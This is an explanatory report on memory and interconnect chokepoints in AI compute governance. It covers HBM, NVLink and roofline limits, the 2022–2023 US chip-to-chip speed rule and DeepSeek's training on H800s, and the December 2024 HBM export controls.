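# Memory and interconnect chokepoints as levers for compute governance

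## How AI chips, memory and networks work together

Compute governance uses rules about computing hardware to influence who builds powerful AI systems and what they do with them. It focuses on hardware because a chip is a physical object that can only be in one place at a time, whereas anyone who obtains a dataset or an algorithm can copy it almost for free. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which later proposals draw on, lists four properties that make computing power governable. Outsiders can detect large AI projects because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, computing power is easy to measure, and a handful of companies dominate several steps of the supply chain.

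Most policy so far has targeted the processor, the part that does the calculations. But to train or run a large AI model, a processor also needs very fast memory beside it and, for big jobs, links to thousands of other processors. Different companies make these parts, often in different countries. A government might act on any of them, but what it could achieve depends on what that part does.

### From the logic die to the data centre

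A die is a single piece of silicon circuitry. An AI chip is usually a package of several dies, including a logic die that does the calculations. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022 and is still a common yardstick, has a logic die of 814 square millimetres with 80 billion transistors, according to NVIDIA (2022). That is close to the limit of about 850 square millimetres that the research organisation Epoch AI gives for a single logic die. Designers who want more computing power in one package therefore put several logic dies side by side. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, has two.

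The logic die has little room for storage. The H100's main on-chip cache holds 50 megabytes, while a large language model occupies tens or hundreds of gigabytes. The rest of the model has to sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers make HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and running tiny vertical connections through them. The H100 has five of these HBM stacks, which hold 80 gigabytes in total.

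The stacks and the logic die sit together on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. In an ordinary computer, data travels between memory and processor through a few narrow channels on a circuit board. The interposer replaces these with thousands of short wires. Each stack has 1,024 pins in the older HBM generations and 2,048 in HBM4, the newest, according to Ma and Patterson's *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). Joining the logic dies and stacks into one working chip is called advanced packaging. Because memory makers produce the stacks separately, before packaging, a government can restrict the memory without restricting the processor, as AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) points out.

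Outside the package, data travels over the interconnect, the links between chips. Nvidia's fastest links, sold as NVLink, let an H100 exchange 900 gigabytes per second with its neighbours, a little over a quarter of what it can exchange with its own memory. These links have to be short because copper loses more of a signal as the signal gets faster. Finn, in *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that* (2026), puts the reach of a plain copper pair at about two metres for 100 gigabits per second and about one metre for 200. So Nvidia packs the chips closely. Its current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) in a single rack. Each GPU carries eight stacks of HBM4, or 576 per rack. Park Ji-eun (박지은, 2026) reported in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month by December 2026.

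Data travels between racks through network cards, switches and, over longer distances, optical fibre. Engineers call the links inside a rack the scale-up network and the links across the data centre the scale-out network. The scale-up network is much faster. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, each GPU has 1.6 terabits (0.2 terabytes) per second of bandwidth through its network card, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. NVLink, the scale-up link, carries 1.8 terabytes per second in each direction, nine times as much.

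### Why processors wait for data

A calculation on a chip involves arithmetic and data movement. The arithmetic time is the number of operations divided by the number the chip can do per second. The data movement time is the number of bytes moved divided by the memory bandwidth, which is how many bytes per second can pass between the memory and the logic die. Chips can usually do both at once, so the slower one determines how long the calculation takes. Which one is slower depends on how many operations the program performs for each byte it moves, as Austin, Douglas and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain in *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of their online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (2025). Below a threshold that differs from chip to chip, data movement is slower and part of the logic die's capacity goes unused.

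The H100's threshold follows from two numbers on its datasheet. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that works only when a model's numbers contain zeros in a regular pattern. Without it the speed is half as high, about 990 trillion. The memory bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes (trillion bytes) per second. Hence:

990 trillion operations per second ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second ≈ 295 operations per byte

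Multiplying two large tables of numbers easily meets that threshold, because each number is used in many multiplications once it has arrived. Generating text falls short because a language model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must move the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from HBM to the logic die, as *A3C3* (2026) describes. A model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. If a single H100 runs this model for a single user, reading the weights at 3.35 terabytes per second takes about 21 milliseconds, which limits the chip to about 48 tokens per second. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token requires 140 billion operations, which the H100 can do in about 0.14 milliseconds. The logic die is therefore idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling the memory's speed would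 nearly halve the wait for each token, while doubling the logic die's speed would barely shorten it.

Operators reduce this problem by serving many users at once. The chip then reads the weights once and applies them to every user's next token. In the example above, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading with about 150 simultaneous users. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, from the Belgian research institute imec, explains why this only helps up to a point. Each user's conversation has its own store of intermediate results, the KV cache, which other users' requests can't use. As conversations get longer, the chip spends more of its time reading these caches, and memory bandwidth again limits its speed.

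Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token uses only some of the weights, so a chip serving a single user reads only part of the model for each token. Chips also answer a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt in parallel, which often keeps the logic die fully occupied. In the second, called decode, it generates the reply. Slow memory is therefore much less of a handicap in prefill than in decode.

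William Wulf and Sally McKee named this mismatch the "memory wall" in 1994. Ma and Patterson found that on Nvidia's products, the speed of 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep growing, although it has not grown with every chip generation. imec puts the threshold of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, at about 280 operations per byte for 16-bit work, slightly below the H100's. Nvidia held the ratio steady by adding more and faster memory, a sign of how much depends on the supply of HBM. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the memory wall and the difficulty of programming the hardware, "not a shortage of compute", as the binding constraints today.

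Standard measures of computing power mostly leave out memory and networks. Analysts often add up different chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100. Epoch AI, which uses the measure, notes that it is an on-paper comparison that excludes memory. Two chips with the same rating can differ widely in how fast they produce text.

### Why training needs the network more than inference does

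Training a large model would take far too long on one chip, so developers split the work across many. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds an identical copy of the model and processes a different portion of the training text. Each copy uses its portion to compute a gradient, a list of corrections to the weights. These gradients differ because the text differs, so the copies would diverge if each applied only its own. To stay identical, they combine their gradients at the end of every step and all make the same update. The same textbook's chapter *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* shows that exchanging gradients is the only communication this arrangement needs.

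Each exchange moves a lot of data, though, because a gradient contains one number for every weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per number, the gradient is 140 gigabytes at each step, however much text each copy has read. An operator with slow links can compensate by giving each chip more text per step, so that the arithmetic takes at least as long as the transfer. For Google's TPU v5p, an AI chip, How To Scale Your Model calculates a minimum of 2,550 tokens per chip per step in the basic layout. Halving the speed of the links would double that minimum. Developers cannot increase the amount of text per step indefinitely, because very large steps bring diminishing returns and sometimes make training unstable.

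Large models add a second kind of traffic because they do not fit on one chip during training. A common training method needs about ten bytes of memory per weight, so an 80-gigabyte chip could hold 8 billion weights at most. Bigger models must be split across several chips, and in one common way of splitting them, the chips exchange intermediate results within every layer of the model. The next calculation cannot begin until those results arrive, whereas chips can send gradients in the background while other work continues.

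Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, puts different demands on the network. Because the weights no longer change, a server in Paris and another in Seoul can each hold a full copy and answer requests without communicating with each other. The traffic in and out is mostly text, a few kilobytes at a time.

This contrast holds between complete copies of a model, not between individual chips. Ma and Patterson observe that a single copy of a large model now needs several linked chips even for inference, and that these chips exchange small messages so often that the delay on each message matters more than the bandwidth. Operators also often run prefill and decode on separate servers and must then send the KV cache from one to the other. Even so, it is the largest training runs that depend on fast links among great numbers of chips. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for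 Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat this dependence as an opportunity for governance, because whoever can check or limit the links can check or limit the size of a training run.

### What governments want from hardware

A government can use hardware for three purposes. The first is denial, which means keeping certain parties from obtaining chips, or the parts and machines for making them, usually through export controls. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. A company needs a licence from BIS to send a controlled product to a restricted destination, and BIS can refuse. BIS also maintains the Entity List, which names foreign companies, organisations and individuals that the US government regards as a risk to its national security or foreign policy. American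 firms need a licence to supply them with controlled goods, and such licences are hard to get.

Monitoring means knowing who has the chips, how many they have and where. A register of large computing clusters would help with this, as would chips that can prove their location. Verification means checking what the chips are doing, for example whether a company has kept a promise not to train a model above a certain size. The company is called the prover, and the party checking it is called the verifier.

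Denial can work against an unwilling target as long as suppliers comply, but verification usually requires the party being checked to accept equipment or inspectors on its premises. The two can also substitute for each other to some extent. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable knowledge of how chips are used would weaken the case for withholding them, though they concede that governments would need an extremely high level of confidence before relaxing export controls.

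Whether a part is a good target for controls depends on five things: how few companies supply it, how easily an outsider can see or count it, how easily a buyer can replace it, how expensive the controls are to evade, and what harm they do to people they are not aimed at.

HBM is a good candidate for a governance lever because three companies control 97% of production and because it is hard to replace, at least for the largest models. The chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried to do without HBM by filling their processors with fast on-chip memory, but language models outgrew that memory, and Ma and Patterson report that both companies later had to add external DRAM. Network equipment is harder to observe. A single switch or network card can't reveal how large a cluster is, because it has information only about the devices directly connected to it.

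A measure that someone can get round may still be worth having if the workaround is slow or expensive enough. If a rule slowed the NVLink connections on an H100, for instance, the owner could send the data through the ordinary connection to the server's main processor instead. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to work but to reduce performance, because that route carries 128 gigabytes per second on the H100, compared with 900 for NVLink.

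Rules on AI processors affect very little else, because high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Rules on memory factories and network switches could also affect customers who have nothing to do with AI. Equipment that lets a government inspect a training run could also expose trade secrets or be used for surveillance.

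## The 2022 limit on chip-to-chip speed and its removal in 2023

The United States first used the interconnect as an export-control lever in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to deny it access to them. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence only if it passed two thresholds, one for its processing speed and one for the speed of its links to other chips. BIS dropped the link threshold a year later.

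BIS measured processing speed by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation, and it set the threshold at 4,800. A chip could reach that with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations. The link threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, totaled across all the chip's inputs and outputs in both directions, excluding traffic between the chip and its memory. Chips that met both thresholds faced a "presumption of denial", meaning BIS would refuse most applications to send them to China.

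The H100 exceeded both thresholds, with a processing score of about 15,800 and an NVLink speed of 900 gigabytes per second. The NVLink speed of its predecessor, the A100, was 600 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS had therefore set the link threshold at the speed of a chip Nvidia was already selling.

The reasoning behind the limit came partly from supercomputers. The same rule restricted goods bound for supercomputers in China, and BIS cited the country's rapid progress towards exascale machines, which perform a billion billion operations per second. Large training runs, like supercomputer jobs, depend on fast links among thousands of chips, so a chip with fast arithmetic but slow links seemed safer to sell. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies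 (CSIS), sums up the assumption as performance equals quality times quantity.

The link test also had the useful side effect of exempting gaming cards. These can do a great deal of arithmetic but have little need to exchange data with one another, so they stayed below 600 gigabytes per second however powerful they became. BIS could therefore restrict data-centre chips without having to define them.

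### The A800 and H800

The rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, so Nvidia could exempt its best products by lowering one specification, and it chose chip-to-chip speed. The A800 was an A100 with NVLink cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400. (The Congressional Research Service gives 600 as the starting point for both, but that is the A100's figure.) Both modified chips kept the originals' full speed in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

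The H800 also had the H100's ordinary connection to the server's main processor, at 128 gigabytes per second. Together with NVLink, this gave the chip a total of 528 gigabytes per second, still under the limit. Nvidia sold the chips openly, so Chinese companies could buy them without smugglers or shell companies.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

The best-documented evidence on the effect of the slower links comes from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. DeepSeek (2024) reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took less than two months, or 2.664 million chip-hours. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of the time.

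V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token. This design reduces arithmetic but creates a lot of data traffic between chips. The experts, the parts of the model that specialise in different tokens, are spread across chips in different servers. In many layers, each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts, and the results sent back. Engineers call this all-to-all communication, and on slow links it can leave the processors idle.

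DeepSeek avoided the kind of traffic that the H800 handled worst. Many developers split each layer of a model across several chips, a method called tensor parallelism that works best over very fast NVLink. DeepSeek reduced memory use enough to train V3 without tensor parallelism.

For the remaining traffic, DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe. The chips form a pipeline, in which each group holds some of the model's layers and passes its output to the next group. DualPipe breaks the work into small pieces and schedules them so that a chip calculates on one batch of text while the data for another batch is in transit. It feeds batches in from both ends of the pipeline at once. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that this requires two copies of the model's weights and so takes up extra memory. Later work found that feeding batches in from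 both ends was unnecessary.

DeepSeek also wrote its own communication software and sent some of the data as 8-bit numbers, half the usual size. Finally, it relied on InfiniBand, a fast type of data-centre network, to connect its servers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own account of the hardware, describes servers with eight InfiniBand cards, each carrying 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second in each direction. Nvidia had slowed NVLink, which carries traffic inside a server, but not these connections between servers.

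With these measures, DeepSeek reported, nearly all the communication took place while the chips were calculating. A rough check supports this. Zhao and colleagues put the training cost at about 250 billion operations per token, so the whole of pre-training took about 3.7 trillion trillion operations. Dividing by the chip-hours gives:

3.7 × 10²⁴ operations ÷ (2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 386 trillion operations per second per chip

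That is 39% of the H100's peak speed for 16-bit work. The percentage somewhat overstates how fully the chips were used, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit form, for which the peak is twice as high. But chips that spent most of their time waiting for data could not have reached 39%.

V3 is therefore good evidence that a skilled team could train a leading model on chips that the 2022 rule allowed Nvidia to sell. It is much weaker evidence that the slower links did not hinder DeepSeek. DeepSeek did not report the same run on H100s, so the time it lost is unknown, and the workarounds took engineering effort and constrained the model's design. The widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million doesn't show how much the slower links mattered either, because DeepSeek calculated it by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and left out all the earlier research and experiments.

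The evidence is also limited by scale. Zhao and colleagues note that companies such as Google, Meta and xAI have built clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. DeepSeek expects its method to keep hiding the communication as models grow, provided the ratio of calculation to communication stays constant. A run on 2,048 chips can't show whether that would hold on 100,000.

### What replaced the link test

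In October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek published its V3 report, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced rules that took effect that November and brought the A800 and H800 under control. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), attributed the removal of the limit on "interconnect bandwidth" to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. The rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), stated more directly that BIS had learned some chips outside the 2022 controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside them.

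CSIS quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warning companies that if they redesign a chip around a cut-off so that China can use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Controlling the redesigned chips took about a year, and Chinese buyers could keep the ones they bought in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service adds that China's 2020 antitrust terms for Nvidia require the company to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors, which may have helped them to stockpile.

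The new rule judged chips by two measures. The first, total processing performance (TPP), tidied up the old processing score. Commenters had complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation", so BIS based the formula on the multiply-accumulate, a multiplication followed by an addition:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

The 2 is there because datasheets count a multiply-accumulate as two operations. The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. For the H100, using the speed without sparsity, as the rule requires:

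TPP = 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Performance density = 15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

The H800 has the same scores, because neither formula contains link speed. The thresholds for data-centre chips bound for China were:

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, which BIS would presumptively deny |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence, which BIS would presumptively deny |
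| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which had 25 days to demand a licence application |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which had 25 days to demand a licence application |

A chip that fits more than one row falls under the strictest.

Performance density closes a loophole left by TPP alone. Suppose Nvidia had cut the H100's design into quarters and sold each as a separate chip. Each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is below 4,800, and a buyer could connect four of them to match the H100's computing power. But each would also have a quarter of the H100's area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would need a licence. The density threshold of 5.92 is that of a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a die of about 811 square millimetres, close to the largest that factories can make, so the rule in effect holds small chips to the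 standard of a full-sized one.

A designer can lower the density by spreading the same circuits over more silicon, but that is expensive. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so designers can't lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package. Below a TPP of 1,600, neither threshold applies and links can run at any speed.

Dropping the link test also meant that BIS needed another way to spare gaming cards. It switched from a physical property of the chip to a judgement about its intended market, exempting chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. More powerful gaming chips could still go to China after notice to BIS.

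In the 2023 document, BIS told a commenter that it was keeping the transfer-rate parameter for advanced chips, but the revised text for those chips does not contain it. A link threshold of 150 gigabytes per second remains only in a lower tier, which covers far weaker chips and requires licences for countries such as Iran and North Korea.

### Was the lever wrong or the threshold too high?

CSIS argues that BIS overestimated how much of a chokepoint link speed was and underestimated how easily companies could get around the limit. Manufacturers could understate the speed in their specifications, or sell chips with "configurable" links that a customer could speed up after the sale. CSIS names no chip sold in either way, and the 2022 rule already partly covered the second method, since it applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted speed.

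A more serious gap was that makers could understate the speed, because BIS took it from the highest value in the maker's own manual or brochure. But the 2023 rule also takes processing speed from the maker's literature, so this weakness is not specific to limits on chip-to-chip speed. Nvidia didn't need to exploit either gap, since it could publish the chip's lower speed and sell it.

The threshold was generous, since cutting the A100's chip-to-chip speed by a third was enough to bring it under. BIS could have used the lower tier's stricter figure of 150 gigabytes per second, which would have caught the A800 and H800. Nvidia could then have removed NVLink and sold a chip with only the ordinary 128-gigabyte-per-second connection. A server full of such chips could still have used DeepSeek's network cards, which need 50 gigabytes per second each way, but data inside the server would have moved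 less than a third as fast as over the H800's NVLink. Training would probably have been slower and harder to engineer, but not impossible.

A limit low enough to slow the connections between servers would no longer have separated gaming cards from data-centre chips, because gaming cards use the same sort of ordinary connection.

Very slow links do greatly reduce performance, in inference as well as training. Zhao and colleagues calculate how fast a model like V3 could produce text if each chip held one expert and communication were the only constraint. The maximum is 67 tokens per second for each user with network cards running at 50 gigabytes per second, and about 1,200 with a rack-wide NVLink system running at 900 gigabytes per second. Both figures are theoretical, and they are for two kinds of network rather than for the H800 and the H100. Even so, the difference suggests that a much stricter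 limit on chip-to-chip speed would have hurt inference as well, at least for mixture-of-experts models.

The deeper weakness is that engineers can make up for slow links in software. An owner whose chips have slow arithmetic has to buy more of them, but one whose chips have slow links can also reschedule the work, send lower-precision numbers or choose a model that communicates less. Low-communication training methods have since widened those options. The 2022 rule made this weakness worse by letting the seller choose whether to reduce arithmetic speed or link speed, and Nvidia reduced link speed, which its customers could more easily do without.

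A stricter threshold would have made the 2022 rule harder to work around, but link speed was still a poor test because sellers could meet the limit without slowing the processor. BIS never tried a severe limit on interconnects, so the H800 is not evidence that all such limits fail.

Both rules also left out memory. The 2022 test excluded traffic between a chip and its memory, and the 2023 measures, TPP and performance density, depend only on arithmetic and die area. A company could comply with either rule and still equip its chip with the fastest HBM it could buy.

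## The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory

In December 2024 the United States began to control high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a product in its own right. Until then, Chinese companies that designed their own AI chips could buy large amounts of foreign HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that China's own advanced AI chips rely on imported HBM, and that the agency wants to slow China's attempts to make them. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* identifies the main targets as Huawei, which designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer best placed to produce them.

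### Three suppliers

SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States produce 97% of the world's HBM wafers, according to a February 2026 figure from AI Frontiers. Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* cites a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that the two Korean companies together held more than 90% of the market. It also puts HBM at half the total cost of an Nvidia H100, more than the logic die and advanced packaging combined.

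The three companies depended on China to very different degrees. SK Hynix and Micron sold mostly to Nvidia and other non-Chinese customers. Samsung was struggling to meet Nvidia's standard for the newest memory, and China accounted for 20% of its HBM revenue in 2024. Yet Wang also reports that Chinese AI chips used only about 1% of the world's HBM that year. Chinese companies were probably storing much of what they bought from Samsung.

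### How the rule defines HBM

BIS defines controlled memory by its "memory bandwidth density":

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

Exporting HBM to China requires a licence if its memory bandwidth density exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The definition covers any DRAM above that threshold, even if it doesn't follow the industry's HBM standard. BIS limited density rather than bandwidth alone for the same reason it had added performance density to the processor rule a year earlier. Chip designers could have stayed under a bandwidth limit by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost.

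HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, moves more than 1.2 terabytes (1,200 gigabytes) per second per stack, according to Micron's *A perspective shift from computation to cognition*. The area at which such a stack would reach the threshold is:

1,200 gigabytes per second ÷ 2 = 600 square millimetres

That is almost three-quarters of the area of the H100's logic die. For HBM4, which Micron rates at over 2.8 terabytes per second, the required area is 1,400 square millimetres, far more than the largest single die that factories can make. So a memory maker can't escape the rule by making its stacks slightly larger or slower. BIS states that every HBM stack in production in December 2024 exceeded the threshold.

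If the stack sits inside a package, the rule calculates density using the package's area instead of the stack's. Read literally, the definition would exclude a single HBM3E stack in an otherwise empty package measuring 25 by 25 millimetres, because its density would be about 1.9. The buyer would still have to remove the stack undamaged and attach it to another chip.

A second threshold, at 3.3, separates older memory from newer:

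| Memory bandwidth density | Sale to a Chinese company in China |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | Not controlled as HBM |
| Above 2 but below 3.3 | Needs a licence, unless the sale meets the conditions of a special exception |
| 3.3 or more | Needs a licence, which BIS would presumptively deny |

The regulation requires a licence above 2 and sets 3.3 as the ceiling for the exception, although CSIS gives 3.3 as the point at which the nationwide control begins. CSIS cites an analysis by Timothy Prickett Morgan, co-editor of the technology site The Next Platform, which found that HBM2, introduced in 2016, is below 3.3 and that its successor HBM2E and everything newer are above it. Government officials told CSIS that they meant to allow HBM2 exports under strict conditions.

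The same licensing rule applies to Macau and the other members of a group of 24 countries that includes Iran, Russia and North Korea. BIS will normally approve a licence if neither the buyer nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places, so foreign companies operating in China get easier treatment.

### The exception for older memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets the conditions for selling older memory without a licence. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed allied country. The company that designed the chip must buy the memory directly, not through a distributor, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging plant. The finished chip must generally stay below the thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density that apply to AI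 processors.

If the packaging plant belongs to an American or allied company, it only has to confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the finished chips to the designer. Any other plant, including a Chinese one, must return the finished chips to the exporter. The exporter then counts the stacks inside them and compares the total with the number it shipped. If the two differ by more than 1%, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before it delivers the chips or sends more memory. If it can't, it must report to BIS within 60 days. The exception doesn't cover packaging at a Chinese factory that also makes advanced chips.

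This check brings some monitoring into a rule whose main purpose is denial, though it doesn't track the chips once the designer has them.

BIS also issued a temporary licence for foreign companies' plants in China that assemble, test or distribute products for customers elsewhere. It included HBM in the licence to give companies time to adjust, and the 2024 rule set that part to expire on 31 December 2026. BIS left the conditions of the exception itself unchanged when it updated its online text in February 2025.

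### Memory inside a finished chip

The control applies to HBM sold separately. Once a stack is part of a larger product, BIS applies the controls for that product instead. A package that contains both HBM and logic falls outside the memory control if its "dominant function" is processing. Its total processing performance and performance density then determine whether it needs a licence.

Every HBM stack contains some logic, because the die at the bottom passes data between the memory layers and the processor. A seller could otherwise have argued that a bare stack was a package of memory and logic rather than HBM. BIS therefore specified that HBM permanently attached to a logic die still counts as HBM if that die is only a control interface.

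Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with the 2023 rule, and could still sell it to China under the December rule. The chip carried HBM3, which Huawei could no longer legally buy for its own chips. The H20 was exempt from the memory control because it is mainly a processor, and it was slow enough to pass the processor rule as well. CSIS instead attributes the exemption to the memory being "permanently affixed" to the chip, but the regulation uses those words to describe memory that remains controlled.

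The December 2024 controls still let Chinese buyers get high-bandwidth memory as part of a slow enough processor. This exception also gave smugglers a reason to attach memory stacks to processors just to qualify, as several Taiwanese companies reportedly did.

### How US law reaches a Korean factory

BIS applies the controls to Samsung and SK Hynix through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. A rule that covered only exports from the United States would have stopped Micron from selling high-bandwidth memory to China but left the two Korean companies free to take its Chinese customers.

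Suppose SK Hynix makes an HBM3E stack at its factory in Icheon, South Korea, and Huawei wants to buy it. The stack never enters the United States, so whether US law covers the sale depends on how SK Hynix made the stack. US law applies if the stack is the direct product of certain American technology or software. It also applies if the factory, or a "major component" of it, which can be a single machine, is the product of such technology. CSIS reports that Samsung and SK Hynix make all their chips with American equipment.

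Since October 2022, a version of the foreign direct product rule has covered advanced computing products bound for China or for certain Chinese companies. BIS applied this version to HBM by adding HBM to the control list entry that already contained AI processors, so it didn't have to write a new version for memory.

The stack in Icheon is therefore subject to US export law. Its density is above 3.3 and the buyer is Chinese, so SK Hynix needs a licence that BIS would presumptively deny. Huawei can't avoid the licence requirement by ordering through a subsidiary in Vietnam, because it applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate.

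CSIS notes that BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports and so depends heavily on companies to police their own sales. Samsung and SK Hynix have strong reasons to comply, since they need American machines and sell to American customers. A small trading company set up to resell memory has much less reason to comply.

BIS extended the principle further for chipmaking machines. A foreign machine can now fall under US law merely because it contains a chip made with American tools. Almost all modern chipmaking machines contain chips, and BIS presumes that every chip was made with at least one American tool. CSIS calls this a "remarkable expansion" that could conceivably cover the chipmaking equipment of every company on Earth. US law normally exempts foreign goods with small amounts of American content, often up to 25% of their value. BIS removed that exemption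 for listed machines that contain an American chip.

BIS then exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from much of the machine rule. It reasoned that their governments belong to international export-control agreements and have the authority to control important machines themselves. The exemption depends on which country the machine is shipped from. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, can export from Japan under Japanese law, but US law may apply if it ships the same machine from a non-exempt country.

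South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on the list, though a country can earn similar treatment by adopting equivalent controls. Officials told CSIS they hoped this would persuade South Korea to join the arrangement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. CSIS suggests the Korean government might prefer to stay out and let US law bind its companies, because China would then have less reason to retaliate against it. The exemption applies only to equipment, so no country's memory makers benefit from it.

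### Controls on the tools for making HBM

Cutting off China's HBM imports would have little lasting effect if Chinese factories could buy the machines to make HBM themselves. The December 2024 controls also cover 24 types of equipment and three types of software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

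Some of these machines make the vertical connections that run through a stack. A manufacturer etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon, fills them with metal and later etches away the back of the wafer until the connections are exposed. BIS restricted machines for both etching steps. The control on hole-etching machines covers only those that can etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 microns per minute, with depths that vary by no more than 2% across a wafer. BIS believes older products don't need such narrow holes, so the makers of those products can keep buying simpler machines.

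BIS also changed its definition of advanced DRAM. The old definition was based on the spacing of the circuit's features, with a cut-off of 18 nanometres. A manufacturer could stay outside it and still fit much more memory into the same area by arranging the cells more compactly or stacking dies. The new definition covers DRAM with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square microns or with more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre of footprint. HBM easily exceeds the density threshold because its stacked layers share the footprint of a single die. Micron's HBM3E stack holds 24 gigabytes, or 192 gigabits, and would need a footprint of about 667 square millimetres to stay within that threshold.

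Some of the strictest US controls bar American companies from knowingly supplying almost anything to Chinese factories that make advanced DRAM. BIS said it intended the new definition of advanced DRAM to prevent later workarounds, especially the production of HBM, rather than to change the current effect of those controls.

The new controls don't cover machines for hybrid bonding, which joins the layers of a stack without solder bumps. This makes the stack thinner and reduces its power use, and AI Frontiers expects future generations of HBM to depend on it. The gap matters less for the generations that Chinese companies are making or developing now, but it gives them time to buy the machines before they need them. AI Frontiers proposes adding hybrid-bonding machines to the controls, along with tools that check the alignment of layers and tools that cut dies cleanly from a wafer.

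Japanese and Dutch companies can also still sell China older immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers. A factory can make finer circuits with these machines by printing a layer in several passes instead of one, but this is slower and produces more defective dies.

### The Entity List and CXMT

In a companion rule, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Most are Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment and their subsidiaries, and a few are in Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Morgan Lewis notes that nine of the new entries and seven revised ones carry extra restrictions on foreign-made goods.

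These listings matter because many machines are useful for both old and advanced chips. BIS requires a licence to send a machine useful only for advanced chips anywhere in China. For a more versatile machine, the seller generally needs a licence only if the buyer is on the Entity List or the seller knows the buyer will use it for advanced chips. Buyers can lie about how they will use it. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC obtained American equipment through shell companies and partner firms. When a buyer is listed, the seller no longer has to judge how the buyer will use the machine, but an unlisted shell company can still deceive the seller.

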